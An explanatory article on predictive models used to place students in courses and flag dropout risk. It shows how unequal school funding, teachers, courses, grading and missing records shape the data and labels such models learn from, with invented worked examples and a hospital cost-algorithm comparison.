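# Predictive student tracking and the school resource gaps in its data

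## What student tracking is and how a prediction system sorts students

Student tracking is the practice of placing students in different courses, levels or types of school according to their measured or judged ability. For most of its history, schools have based these placements on tests, grades and teachers' opinions. Over the past two decades, many schools, colleges and education authorities have added statistical models, which use the records of earlier students to estimate how a current student will do, such as whether she will pass algebra or leave high school without a diploma. The estimate then helps determine which course she takes or how much support she gets.

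These models use records from schools with unequal funding, teachers and courses, so their predictions can repeat those inequalities in new placement decisions. A model may also predict a student's performance better than the single placement test or teacher's hunch it replaces.

### Forms of tracking

In the United States, tracking starts early. In a spring 2023 survey by the research organization RAND, more than 40 percent of elementary school principals said their school grouped children by math level, mostly within a single classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *Can you take algebra in eighth grade?* (2024). Nearly 70 percent of middle school principals reported grouping by math level, usually in separate classes.

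Much of the American argument over tracking concerns one course, Algebra 1. It opens the usual high school math sequence, and a student who takes it in eighth grade can reach calculus by the end of high school. In the RAND survey, 65 percent of principals said that their school offered algebra in eighth grade only to certain students, and another 20 percent said that any eighth grader could take it. *High-Achieving Black and Latino Students Are Often Shut Out of Algebra 1* (Schwartz, 2025) reports an analysis by the testing organization NWEA of 162,000 eighth graders in 22 states, where 58 percent of schools offered the course. Elsewhere NWEA gives 42 percent. Even a fair placement rule cannot put students in a course that their school does not offer, and schools with many low-income students are less likely to offer this one. In the 22-state data, 80 percent of the schools with the fewest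 low-income students offered it, compared with 46 percent of those with the most.

High schools often teach the same subject at several levels. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) describes a district in California's Bay Area that used to place ninth graders at or below grade level in remedial pre-algebra, algebra with extra support, or ordinary algebra. The remaining third of ninth graders went straight into geometry or a harder course.

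Colleges track too, chiefly through remedial courses, for which students pay tuition but earn no credit toward a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) reports that at least 71 percent of US colleges use a test to sort students into courses. Germany and some other countries go further and send children to different types of secondary school, in most German states from about age ten. American cities with selective high schools have a milder version of this, and there one form of tracking can lead to another. Chalkbeat notes that many Philadelphia students cannot get into the city's most selective high school because their middle schools do not offer algebra.

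### How schools placed students before prediction models

Most schools still combine several kinds of evidence. *Math Tracking Starts as Early as Elementary School, a New Study Finds* (Schwartz, 2024) reports RAND's findings that 85 percent of principals relied on diagnostic or interim tests and 83 percent considered teachers' recommendations. Parents' requests counted in half of the low-poverty schools but only 30 percent of the high-poverty ones. For the later grades, most of the math teachers interviewed for *Secondary Mathematics Instruction in Classes with Mostly Lower- and Mostly Higher-Achieving Students* (Wang, Schweig and colleagues, 2026) described policies based mainly on test or course-grade data.

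Discretion can work against some students. NWEA studied students who had scored in the top fifth in math in fifth grade and whose schools offered eighth-grade algebra. Of the Asian students in this group, 84 percent took the course, compared with 68 percent of white and Latino students and 60 percent of Black students. NWEA's lead researcher attributed part of the gap to schools placing students based on teacher recommendations and parental advocacy. That is plausible, but the scores were three years old by eighth grade, and some of the gap may be due to changes during those years.

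Several states have responded by limiting discretion. Texas and North Carolina automatically enroll students with high enough scores unless the family opts out. A 2015 California law requires districts to use transparent, nondiscretionary methods. The Bay Area district followed that law and sorted incoming students by transcripts and test scores, but its math classes were still divided by race and ethnicity because Black and Hispanic students more often arrived with scores below grade level. In Union Public Schools, a district in and around Tulsa, Oklahoma, a one-time test in fifth grade mostly picked out children from whiter and wealthier elementary schools. The district made its advanced classes more diverse by adding discretion. It let children retake the test and let teachers recommend promising students regardless of their scores.

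An objective rule removes one source of inequality, the judgment of the person who places students, but leaves in place whatever produced the students' scores. The same is true of a prediction model, which is a more elaborate rule of this kind.

### One student, step by step

Wake County, North Carolina, has used a fairly simple system to place students in accelerated math in seventh grade. According to REL Central (2026), a federally funded research laboratory, the district uses a model that predicts each student's chance of success on the state algebra exam from all of the student's earlier state test scores. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of any such system.

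The district starts with past records, such as those of 10,000 former students who took algebra. These records are the *training data*. From each record, the district selects facts that it will also know about current students when it has to decide. These facts are the *inputs*, which here are the student's math scores in fifth and sixth grade. Other systems add attendance, course grades, family income, or facts about the school and its neighborhood. Each record must also contain the *label*, the outcome the district wants to predict, which here is whether the student passed the algebra exam.

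A computer then fits the model. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a school system predicting students' grade averages. The model gives each input a weight and produces a prediction for every past student. The procedure compares each prediction with that student's label and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, works this way, and Gillani and colleagues stress that neural networks, despite their mystique, work in a fundamentally similar way.

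Suppose that the fitted rule comes out as follows, with test scores measured in standard deviations above or below the state average:

z = 0.4 + 1.2 × (sixth-grade score) + 0.5 × (fifth-grade score)

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line only converts z into a number between 0 and 1. A current sixth grader scored 0.5 above average this year and 0.2 below it last year. Her z is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.9, which gives a chance of about 71 percent. That is her *score*. The district has set a *cut-off* of 70 percent, so her *placement* is the accelerated class. If she had scored 0.4 this year instead of 0.5, a difference of perhaps a question or two on the test, her chance would have been 69 percent and she would have stayed in the ordinary class.

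A model's weights reflect correlations in past data, which may not be causal. APM Reports' *Under a Watchful Eye* (2019) gives a deliberately absurd example. If past college dropouts had tended to take classes on Thursdays and graduates had not, a model would give lower scores to current students with Thursday classes.

People choose the cut-off, and the choice matters as much as the model. REL Central cites Huang and colleagues' 2014 study of eighth-grade algebra students. Those who had scored exactly at the state's proficiency line in sixth-grade math had a less than 40 percent chance of reaching proficiency in algebra. For those who had scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher, the chance was 50 percent. A district that used the official proficiency line as its cut-off would admit many students who were more likely than not to fall short. NWEA's *Getting algebra placement right*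 includes a much stricter benchmark, tied to a 90 percent chance of proficiency. A cut-off that high would admit few students who go on to fail, but it would also exclude many who would have passed.

### Calibration, false alarms and missed cases

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. About 70 of every 100 students given a 70 percent chance of passing should pass. Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, points out that calibration differs from accuracy and that developers often neglect calibration. For example, if 60 percent of all students pass algebra, a model that gives every student a 60 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding between them.

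Once a school applies a cut-off, it can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a student whom the system flags as likely to fail or drop out, and who would have been fine. A *missed case* is a student whom it does not flag and who does fail or drop out. Imagine 1,000 ninth graders, of whom 100 will leave without graduating, and a system that flags 150:

| | Will drop out | Will graduate |
|---|---|---|
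| Flagged | 60 | 90 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed cases) | 810 |

The system classifies 870 students correctly, or 87 percent. A system that flagged nobody would be correct for about 900. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when the outcome is rare, and it is more useful to count missed dropouts and false alarms separately. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed dropouts but increases false alarms. The school might then catch 80 of the 100 future dropouts, but with 220 false alarms, its counselors would have 300 students to see instead of 150.

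Accuracy is more informative for algebra, where passing and failing are both common. The models in the Huang study were right 75 percent of the time when they used sixth-grade state test scores and 78 percent when they used seventh-grade scores.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the prediction is used. A false alarm in a dropout warning system may send a student to an unnecessary meeting. A mistake in college placement may make her pay for a term of remedial classes. The placement mistake also doesn't show up in the records, because a student who never took the college-level course has no result in it to check the prediction against. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

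### Four uses of a score

The use described so far is course placement, in which the score determines what the student will be taught. Examples include Wake County's model and the algorithms that Bergman and colleagues tested at seven colleges.

A dropout warning, in principle, changes only how much attention a student receives. Purdue University's Course Signals, which began in 2007, put a red, yellow or green light on a student's course page and prompted the instructor to get in touch. Georgia State University checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course. Dutta describes both systems but is cautious about their results. Critics traced part of Purdue's reported gain in retention to a selection effect, since students who stayed longer had more chances to take a Course Signals class. At Georgia State,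 the extra advisers and small grants probably mattered more than the model. In schools, many warning systems are simple lists of thresholds for absences and grades, but trained models are spreading, and some now make predictions before a school year has produced any data. Education Week (2026) reported that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has a tool that forecasts which students will be chronically absent. The tool's developers found that models designed for one state also worked in others.

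In practice, the same prediction can serve as a warning or influence a student's placement. Georgetown University notes that colleges use predictive systems to identify and support students at risk of failing in their intended major, and sometimes to redirect them out of it. An adviser who sees a red light beside an engineering student's name can offer tutoring or suggest another degree.

In grade estimation, a model's output replaces an exam result. England's exam regulator used such a model in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the A-level exams that universities base admission on. The model drew on each school's past results. A student graded this way has no later course in which to prove the estimate wrong before it counts against her.

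Finally, a state can use predictions to fund schools, giving them extra money for each student whom a model rates as at risk. Nevada has done this with a commercial risk score. A low risk estimate, which would help a student in course placement, then means less money for her school.

### How common these systems are

Writers still repeat a figure from 2014–15 that about half of US public high schools have an early warning system. More recently, the School Pulse Panel, a federal survey of principals by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), found that in June 2025, 62 percent of public schools used a universal screening tool to identify students at risk (Education Research Report, *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results*, 2025).

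The two numbers do not show a trend, because the new one covers elementary and middle schools as well as high schools, and its questionnaire, NCES's *Appendix C2 SPP 2024-25* (2024), defines the tool broadly. Early warning systems count, and so would a spreadsheet that lists everyone with poor attendance and low grades. The share of schools that use a trained statistical model must therefore be smaller than 62 percent, perhaps much smaller.

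More than 1,400 colleges and universities have predictive analytics systems, according to Georgetown University. APM Reports counted more than 30 companies selling such tools in 2019, in a market worth $500 million. It is harder to tell how common placement by predicted chance of success is, because the available surveys count tests and recommendations but do not list models separately.

### The student or the school

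The 100 students in the earlier example, each with a predicted 70 percent chance of passing algebra, might be split evenly between two schools. At the first, an experienced algebra teacher teaches the course, and 42 of the 50 students pass. At the second, a string of substitutes teaches it, and 28 of the 50 pass. In total, 70 students pass, so the model is calibrated. But the real chance of passing was 84 percent at the first school and 56 percent at the second, even though the students' test records were the same.

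If the district added the school to the model as an input, the predictions would become more accurate. But with a cut-off at 70 percent, all 50 students in the second school would lose their places in the course, including the 28 who would have passed. If the district leaves the school out, 22 of those 50 students will enter a class that they will fail as things stand. The district could also find the second school a teacher, but that option is outside the model. The test scores used as inputs also partly reflect who taught the student and with what resources, so it is unclear how far the model's score describes the student rather than the school.

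## How unequal school resources enter student records

Two students of equal ability can leave two schools with very different records. School resources, meaning a school's money, teachers, courses, counselors and buildings, can affect a record in at least four ways. Students who get less teaching learn less and score lower. Students can't take courses that their school doesn't offer. Schools also differ in how they grade the same work and punish the same conduct. Some schools leave fields blank, and model developers then fill them with estimates.

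| Route | Example of a field | How the school can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less learning | Sixth-grade state math score | A year of substitute teachers lowers it |
| Missing courses | Highest math course completed | It can't be calculus if nobody there teaches calculus |
| Different standards | Algebra 1 course grade | One school gives a B for work that earns a C elsewhere |
| Missing values | Fifth-grade state math score | The field is blank, and a developer enters an average |

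### The size of the resource gaps

New York spent about $29,900 per student in fiscal year 2022 and Utah about $9,600, according to the Census Bureau. Part of that difference reflects higher salaries and prices in New York. *Equal Is Not Good Enough* (2022), a report by the advocacy organization EdTrust, found that districts with the most students of color received 16 percent less state and local money per student than those with the fewest, a gap of about $2,700. Districts with the most poverty received 5 percent less than those with the least, a gap of about $800. Neither comparison includes federal money, much of which goes to poorer schools.

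Most national figures on teachers and courses come from the Civil Rights Data Collection (CRDC), a mandatory survey of public schools that the federal government has run roughly every two years since 1968. The Education Department published the newest round, which covers 2023–24, in September 2026, more than eight months late. It first released only raw files, then added a summary at the end of that month. The summary compares boys and girls in calculus but omits race, according to *Disappearing Data Act*, a post by the math education advocacy group Just Equations. Gopalan, Frankenberg and Morgan (2026), in *Look Again*, analyzed the new data and again found inequities in discipline and in access to advanced courses. The 2021–22 round is still the best source of official national figures by race on most of these points.

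Najarro (2025) reports in *What the Latest Civil Rights Data Show About Racial Disparities in Schools* that about 537,700 students in that round attended schools where fewer than half of the teachers met all state certification requirements. They were only 1 percent of all students, but 68 percent of them were Black or Latino. Inexperienced teachers are more common. In the 2013–14 round, 11 percent of Black students and 9 percent of Latino students attended schools where more than a fifth of the teachers were in their first year, compared with 5 percent of white students.

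The table shows the percentage of high schools offering each course over time. The figures come from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Education's *Student Access to and Enrollment in Mathematics, Science, and Computer Science Courses* (2024). "High" means that more than 75 percent of a school's students are Black or Latino, and "low" means that fewer than 25 percent are.

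| Course | 2013–14, high | 2013–14, low | 2020–21, high | 2020–21, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra II | 71 | 84 | 80 | 86 |
| Advanced math | not listed | not listed | 61 | 71 |
| Calculus | 33 | 56 | 35 | 54 |
| Chemistry | 65 | 78 | 74 | 79 |
| Physics | 48 | 67 | 56 | 64 |

The physics gap fell from 19 points to 8, mostly because more high-enrollment schools began to offer the course. The calculus gap hardly changed, and the 2021–22 figures were again 35 and 54 percent.

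These are percentages of schools, and small schools offer fewer courses, so they overstate how many students lack access to a course. In 2020–21, 48 percent of high schools offered calculus, but 53 percent of high school students attended a school that offered calculus and eight other standard math, science and computing courses. Among Asian students, 69 percent attended such a school, compared with 55 percent of white students, 51 percent of Latino students, 47 percent of Black students and 32 percent of American Indian or Alaska Native students.

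Schools and districts report all of this data themselves. Sawchuk and Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Releases Data on Schools’ Racial Disparities Months Late*, note that earlier rounds contained anomalies, which past administrations worked with districts to correct. The questions also change. According to NPR's *Federal civil rights data about students is finally out*, the first Trump administration cut back questions on school spending, teacher absenteeism and course access, and the 2023–24 round added one on teacher retention. Anyone who matches ten years of student records with the resources of each student's school will find gaps in the second half of the data.

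### Less teaching and lower scores

Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff estimated in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014) that a teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising scores added about 0.14 standard deviations to students' math results in a year. Under the invented placement rule in the previous section, a drop of 0.1 was enough to keep a student out of the accelerated class. One year with a somewhat weaker teacher could therefore keep out any student near the cut-off.

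Surveys can record teachers' certification and seniority, but these are poor guides to which teachers are better. The main exception is that teachers tend to improve a good deal after their first year, so a school that hires many beginners each fall is probably giving its students less effective teaching.

The lower score correctly shows that the student knows less math, and she may well find algebra harder. But a district that treats the score as a measure of her ability will underestimate what she could do with better teaching.

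### Courses missing from the transcript

A student's record may list precalculus as her highest math course because she decided against calculus, the school kept her out of it, or the school did not offer it. The entry is the same in all three cases. Gaps in course offerings begin before high school. In 2020–21, 39 percent of middle schools with seventh or eighth grades offered no Algebra I.

Missing courses, though, do not explain most of the racial gap in calculus enrollment. In 2020–21, Black students made up 15 percent of high school enrollment and 7 percent of calculus enrollment, while white students made up 48 and 55 percent. A Black student was therefore only about 40 percent as likely as a white student to be taking calculus. The difference in access to the full range of courses, 47 against 55 percent, is much too small to explain that gap. Most of it must arise among students whose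 schools do teach calculus, through earlier preparation, placement decisions and students' own choices. Earlier preparation also depends partly on resources, but it enters the record through test scores and grades.

Transcripts also change when schools reorganize. Just Equations cites research by Policy Analysis for California Education, a university research center, which found that nearly 10 percent of the state's schools stopped offering calculus between 2014–15 and 2023–24. Some began letting students take it at a community college instead, which is a reasonable substitute for those who do. Nationally, however, students use such programs unequally. The U.S. Department of Education found that white students made up 48 percent of high school enrollment in 2020–21 but 60 percent of enrollment in courses that count for both high school and college. A model trained on records from 2015 would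 also have learned what a transcript without calculus meant when the student's school still offered the course.

### The same work, different grades

In 2020–21, 87 percent of white eighth graders who took Algebra I passed it, compared with 78 percent of Black eighth graders. Each school applies its own standard for passing, so this nine-point gap reflects differences in both learning and grading.

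A common exam can help separate the two. In *Grade Inflation in High Schools* (2018), Seth Gershenson compared Algebra 1 grades in North Carolina with results on the state's end-of-course exam. More than a third of the students who got a B in the course failed to reach proficiency on the exam. Between 2005 and 2016, the median grade point average (GPA) rose by 0.27 points in affluent schools and 0.17 in less affluent ones. A model that treated GPAs from all schools as equivalent would have given students at the affluent schools a small and growing advantage.

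For placement, it matters more whether grades predict what happens later. *High School GPAs and ACT Scores as Predictors of College Completion* (Allensworth and Clark, 2020) studied graduates of Chicago's public high schools who went straight to a four-year college. GPA predicted who would finish college much better than the ACT, a national college admission test. The chance of finishing was about 20 percent for students with a GPA below 1.5 and about 80 percent for those at 3.75 or above. The odds rose with GPA by a similar amount at every high school. ACT scores were only weakly linked to graduation, and the strength of the link varied from school to school. These findings contrast with what many people assume, which is that ACT scores are comparable between schools and grades are not.

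In a study of one city, limited to students who had already reached a four-year college, students with the same GPA or ACT score graduated from college at very different rates depending on which high school they had attended. So although GPA ranks students well within a school, a 3.0 from one school does not carry the same chance of a degree as a 3.0 from another. The difference could come from stricter grading at some schools, better teaching, better advice about colleges, or families who can afford to keep a child enrolled.

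Gershenson found that algebra exam scores predicted ACT math scores better than course grades did. I see no real conflict with the Chicago result, because a test is good at predicting another test, while grades also reflect attendance and finished homework, which a student needs to get through four years of college.

### The same conduct, different discipline

A count of suspensions depends on both what a student did and how the school responded. In 2021–22, Black boys were 8 percent of K–12 students and 22 percent of those suspended out of school. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Nationally, Black Girls Receive More Frequent and More Severe Discipline in School* (2024) that Black girls were 15 percent of girls in public schools in 2017–18 but received almost half of girls' suspensions and expulsions.

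Such figures alone can't show that schools treat the same behavior differently, because behavior may differ too. In *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (2021), Nathan Barrett and colleagues made a more direct comparison by examining fights in Louisiana between one Black and one white student. The Black student received a longer suspension on average, but only by about one day for every 20 fights. This difference in punishment for the same incident was far too small to explain the whole gap.

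Differences between schools may matter more. *The School to Prison Pipeline* (2019), by Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming, studies a redrawing of school boundaries in Charlotte, North Carolina, that sent similar children from the same neighborhoods to different middle schools. Those assigned to a stricter school, with a suspension rate one standard deviation higher, were 15 to 20 percent more likely to be arrested and jailed as adults. A school's strictness can therefore affect both a student's suspension record and the later outcomes that a model learns to predict from it.

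Staffing is one plausible reason schools respond differently. Najarro reports that 12 percent of the schools with a police officer or security guard in 2021–22 had no counselor, and that Black students were 1.3 times as likely as white students to attend such a school. Even a close investigation may not establish the cause in a given district. Toledo, Ohio, agreed in 2020 to a federal settlement over discriminatory discipline, but according to The Hechinger Report, a later monitoring report found that teachers and administrators still hadn't identified the cause of the disparity.

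Discipline records also depend on the year. In 2020–21, when 88 percent of schools mixed in-person and online teaching, only about 1 percent of students received an out-of-school suspension, so a clean record from that year is weak evidence of good behavior.

### Blank fields and what fills them

There is less direct evidence that poorer schools leave more fields blank, but there are good reasons to expect it. Children from poor families change schools more often, and their scores from another state or a private school may not transfer. A student who misses the test has no score, and an understaffed school office has less time to track down missing records.

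Data can also be missing for entire school systems. Puerto Rico taught only online in 2020–21 but reported nothing for the federal survey's questions on internet access and devices, the resources its students most depended on that year. Just Equations notes that some states report no data on calculus enrollment.

Most prediction methods need a value in every field, so developers *impute* the missing ones, meaning that they enter an estimate. Take the invented placement rule again, with its cut-off of 70 percent, and a boy who scored 0.2 above the state average in sixth grade and 0.8 above it in fifth. His predicted chance of passing algebra is 74 percent, and he gets into the accelerated class. Now suppose that he moved and his fifth-grade score is missing:

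| Fifth-grade score used | Predicted chance | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| His real score, 0.8 | 74 percent | Accelerated |
| State average, 0 | 65 percent | Ordinary |
| Average of his new school, −0.4 | 61 percent | Ordinary |

Filling in a missing fifth-grade score with the school's average is often more accurate across all students, but it makes a strong student look like his classmates. A student who had done worse than the average would gain from it. Imputation moves scores toward the average of whatever group the developer chose, and it does the most harm to strong students in low-scoring schools.

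Some developers add a field that marks the score as missing. The model may learn that students with missing scores fail more often, and so lower a student's predicted chance of passing because she moved. In *Fairness without Imputation* (2022), Haewon Jeong, Hao Wang and Flavio Calmon showed that filling in missing values before training can also make a model less fair, because the filled-in values may be less accurate for one group than for another.

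### Whether money causes the differences

All of this assumes that resources change what students achieve, which many researchers doubted for decades. The doubts began with the Coleman Report of 1966, which Congress had ordered in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The sociologist James Coleman and colleagues surveyed about 600,000 students in some 4,000 schools. After accounting for family background, they found that differences in spending and facilities explained little of the variation in test scores. Teachers mattered more than spending and facilities, and classmates mattered more than teachers.

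In 1968, the economists Samuel Bowles and Henry Levin objected to the order in which Coleman's method accounted for family background and school resources. Richer families tend to live near better-funded schools, so part of the variation in scores could be attributed to either factor. Coleman's method entered family background first and credited it with that shared part, so the effect of schools was bound to look small.

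The economist Eric Hanushek made the most influential case against simply spending more. His 1997 review collected 163 estimates of the link between spending per student and achievement. Of these, 27 percent were positive and statistically significant, 7 percent were negative and significant, and 66 percent were not significant. He concluded that there was no strong or consistent relationship, and that how schools use money matters more than how much they have. Larry Hedges and colleagues had already argued in 1994 that counting results this way is misleading, because many small studies can each miss an effect that shows up when researchers combine them. If money had no effect, there should have been about as many significant negative results as positive ones.

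More fundamentally, most of the older studies compared schools that differed in many ways besides money. States often give extra funds to schools because their students are struggling, which can make spending look useless or even harmful. Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico (2016), in *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes*, avoided this problem by studying court-ordered changes in school funding, which began in the 1970s. They followed children born between 1955 and 1985, and compared those young enough to benefit with older children from the same districts. A 10 percent increase in spending through all 12 years of school led to 0.31 more years of completed education, about 7 percent higher wages, and a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of adult poverty, with the largest gains among children from low-income families.

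Jackson and Claire Mackevicius (2024), in *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?*, combined 31 studies that used changes of this kind. On average, $1,000 more per student for four years raised test scores by 0.032 standard deviations and college-going by 2.8 percentage points.

The test-score effect is small. If both scores in the invented placement rule rose by 0.032, a student's chance of placement would rise from 71 percent to about 72 percent. Even a gap of $2,700 per student would change that chance by only about three percentage points. That could change the placement of students near the cut-off, but it would not account for most of the difference between high- and low-scoring schools. The effect on college-going is larger in practical terms, so a model trained to predict college entry may reflect more of the difference in resources than one trained to predict test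 scores.

Hanushek continued the argument in a 2023 review of the newer research, where he and Danielle Handel stressed that the estimates vary widely and that a district can't predict from an average effect what its next $1,000 will do. That is a fair point about policy, but it no longer supports the view that money makes no difference. Studies of court-ordered spending have made that view hard to defend.

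### School, family and neighborhood in one score

Average scores are a poor guide to how well a school or district teaches. In *Educational Opportunity in Early and Middle Childhood* (2019), Sean Reardon, a sociologist at Stanford, used test results from about 45 million students in more than 11,000 districts. He found almost no relationship between a district's average score in third grade and how much its scores grew from third to eighth grade. Chicago's third graders scored far below the national average, but over the next five years they gained about six years' worth of learning.

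Third-grade scores reflect children's experiences since birth at home, in preschool and in their neighborhoods, as well as their first years of school. Growth in scores after third grade is a better measure of what schools contribute, though Reardon cautions that it doesn't isolate their effect, since families and neighborhoods keep influencing children.

In the 1990s, a federal experiment called Moving to Opportunity gave randomly chosen families in public housing vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. The children's test scores did not clearly improve, but Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found in 2016 that children who moved before age 13 earned about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families got no voucher. A neighborhood, like school spending, can change a child's life considerably without much effect on test scores.

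Family and early childhood probably account for more of the difference in scores between students than school spending does. But no fixed share applies to every student. Imagine two sixth graders who both score 0.4 below the state average:

| | Effect of school | Effect of home and neighborhood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Second student | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

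The first student has had poor teaching and might catch up quickly with a good teacher, while the second already has good teaching and may need a different kind of help. Their records contain only the score in the last column, so a model that uses it makes the same prediction for both students.

More records of the same kind would not solve this. Children from poor families tend to attend poorly resourced schools, and a model divides the shared influence of family and school among whichever inputs it has, much as Coleman's calculation attributed it to the family. How the model divides that influence makes little difference to the accuracy of its predictions, so ordinary training does not correct the division. Researchers have separated the causes only where something outside the family's control, such as a court order, a new boundary or a voucher lottery, changed a child's school or neighborhood.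 Student records seldom include such events.

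## What the models are trained to predict

The outcome a model is trained to predict, called its label, comes from the same schools as its inputs, so unequal resources affect both. If a district trains a model on whether past students passed algebra, the model predicts who would pass with the teachers and classes those students had. To place a current student, the district needs to estimate her chance of passing with the teacher and class she would get.

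### Success under past conditions

Let X stand for a student's record, R for the resources of her algebra course, and Y for her result, with Y = 1 if she passes. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the share of past students with that record who passed. Those students had different resources, so the estimate is an average:

P(Y = 1 | X) = sum over all r of P(Y = 1 | X, R = r) × P(R = r | X)

Here P(Y = 1 | X, R = r) is the pass rate among students who had record X and resources r, and P(R = r | X) is the share of students with record X who had those resources. Placing a student requires P(Y(r) = 1 | X), where Y(r) is the result the student would get with resources r. If students with low scores have usually had weaker teachers, the model's estimate for them mostly reflects how low scorers do with weaker teachers.

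In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) point out that a standard risk model estimates how likely a bad outcome is under past decisions, while its user needs to know how likely it is under the decision being considered. This difference can cause a model to underestimate a student's risk. Suppose a school has always tutored students with a history of failing math, and most of them then passed. A model trained on these records will rate such students as low risk, and the school may stop tutoring them.

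*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a similar problem from the 1990s, when researchers trained models on the deaths of pneumonia patients and one model produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This was probably because doctors gave asthmatics more aggressive care, often in intensive care units. The death records were accurate, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same quality of care, and no hospital had a record of that. Likewise, even flawless records of who passed algebra would not show a district who would pass if all students had the same school resources.

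### Two schools with equally prepared students

Suppose Schools A and B each have 100 students taking algebra, and the two groups are equally well prepared. School A has a qualified algebra teacher, and 80 of its students pass. School B doesn't have one, and 50 pass, though 80 would have passed with a qualified teacher. The district trains a model on these 200 results and applies it to next year's students, who are just as well prepared.

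If the model can distinguish the two schools, it gives every student at school A a score of 0.8 and every student at school B a score of 0.5. These scores are calibrated in both schools, but a cut-off of 0.7 admits every student at A and rejects every student at B, including the 50 who would have passed even without a qualified teacher.

Suppose the district deletes the school's name. If nothing else in the records differs between the schools, every student scores 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5, and nobody gets in. Usually something else differs. Say 90 of A's students and 10 of B's live north of a river, and the model includes the student's neighborhood. A student from the north then scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, and a student from the south scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

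| What the scores are based on | Scores at A | Scores at B | Admitted from A | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Neighborhood | 0.77 for 90, 0.53 for 10 | 0.77 for 10, 0.53 for 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Results if both schools had a qualified teacher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the school's name but keeping the neighborhood changes only 20 of the 200 placements, and the changes make little sense, because the ten students admitted from B still have a 50 percent chance of passing while the ten excluded from A have an 80 percent chance. Neighborhood would matter less if it were more weakly linked to school. If 60 of A's students and 40 of B's lived in the north, northerners would score 0.68 and nobody would get in. But a real model has many inputs, and several weak clues together can identify a school almost as well as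 its name. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020) argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that, since most data carry some bias, a developer who wants to delete every suspect input must either delete nearly everything or keep biased data.

Hiring a teacher for B would not by itself produce the last row of the table. The old model would still score B's students at 0.5, because its training data come from the years without a teacher. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "zombie predictions", from a 2018 article by Koepke and Robinson, for forecasts that overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms.

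To estimate the 0.8 for School B, the district has to use School A's results. That works here because the example makes the students equally prepared. Liu, Raji and colleagues list what has to be true in general:

- The records must include everything that affected both which teacher a student got and how well she did.
- Among students with similar records, some must have had each kind of teacher.
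- One student's placement must not change another student's result. This fails if the district fills B's vacancy with A's teacher.

The first condition is doubtful in most districts, because students at poorly resourced schools often differ from others in ways that their records don't show.

Whether 0.5 or 0.8 is the right score depends on the teaching B's students will get. If B will still have no algebra teacher next year, 0.5 is right, and a counselor who told a family 0.8 would mislead them. If the district plans to teach the class at a central site with a qualified teacher, 0.8 is right. A college that places graduates of both schools in its own math courses is closer to the second case, because the graduates would all have the college's instructors. Years of unequal teaching may still have left them with different preparation.

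### Label choice and the health-care case

Developers often can't record the outcome they care about, so they train a model to predict a recorded one instead. A well-known example of this going wrong comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that helped select patients for programs offering extra care to people with complex health needs. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the programs treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

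The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, Black patients actually cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attributed to unequal access to care and to how the health system treated Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Selecting equally sick patients would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

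The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 percent | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 percent | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent |
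| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent |

All three predicted reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its national data. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. Doctors' review of the scores had reduced it much less. Of the patients who entered the hospital's program after that review, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if enrollment had been random among patients with similar scores.

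School labels such as passing algebra depend on both preparation and access to teaching, much as medical spending depends on both illness and access to care. In either case, a calibrated model's scores can reflect differences in access even after the developer removes the most obvious input.

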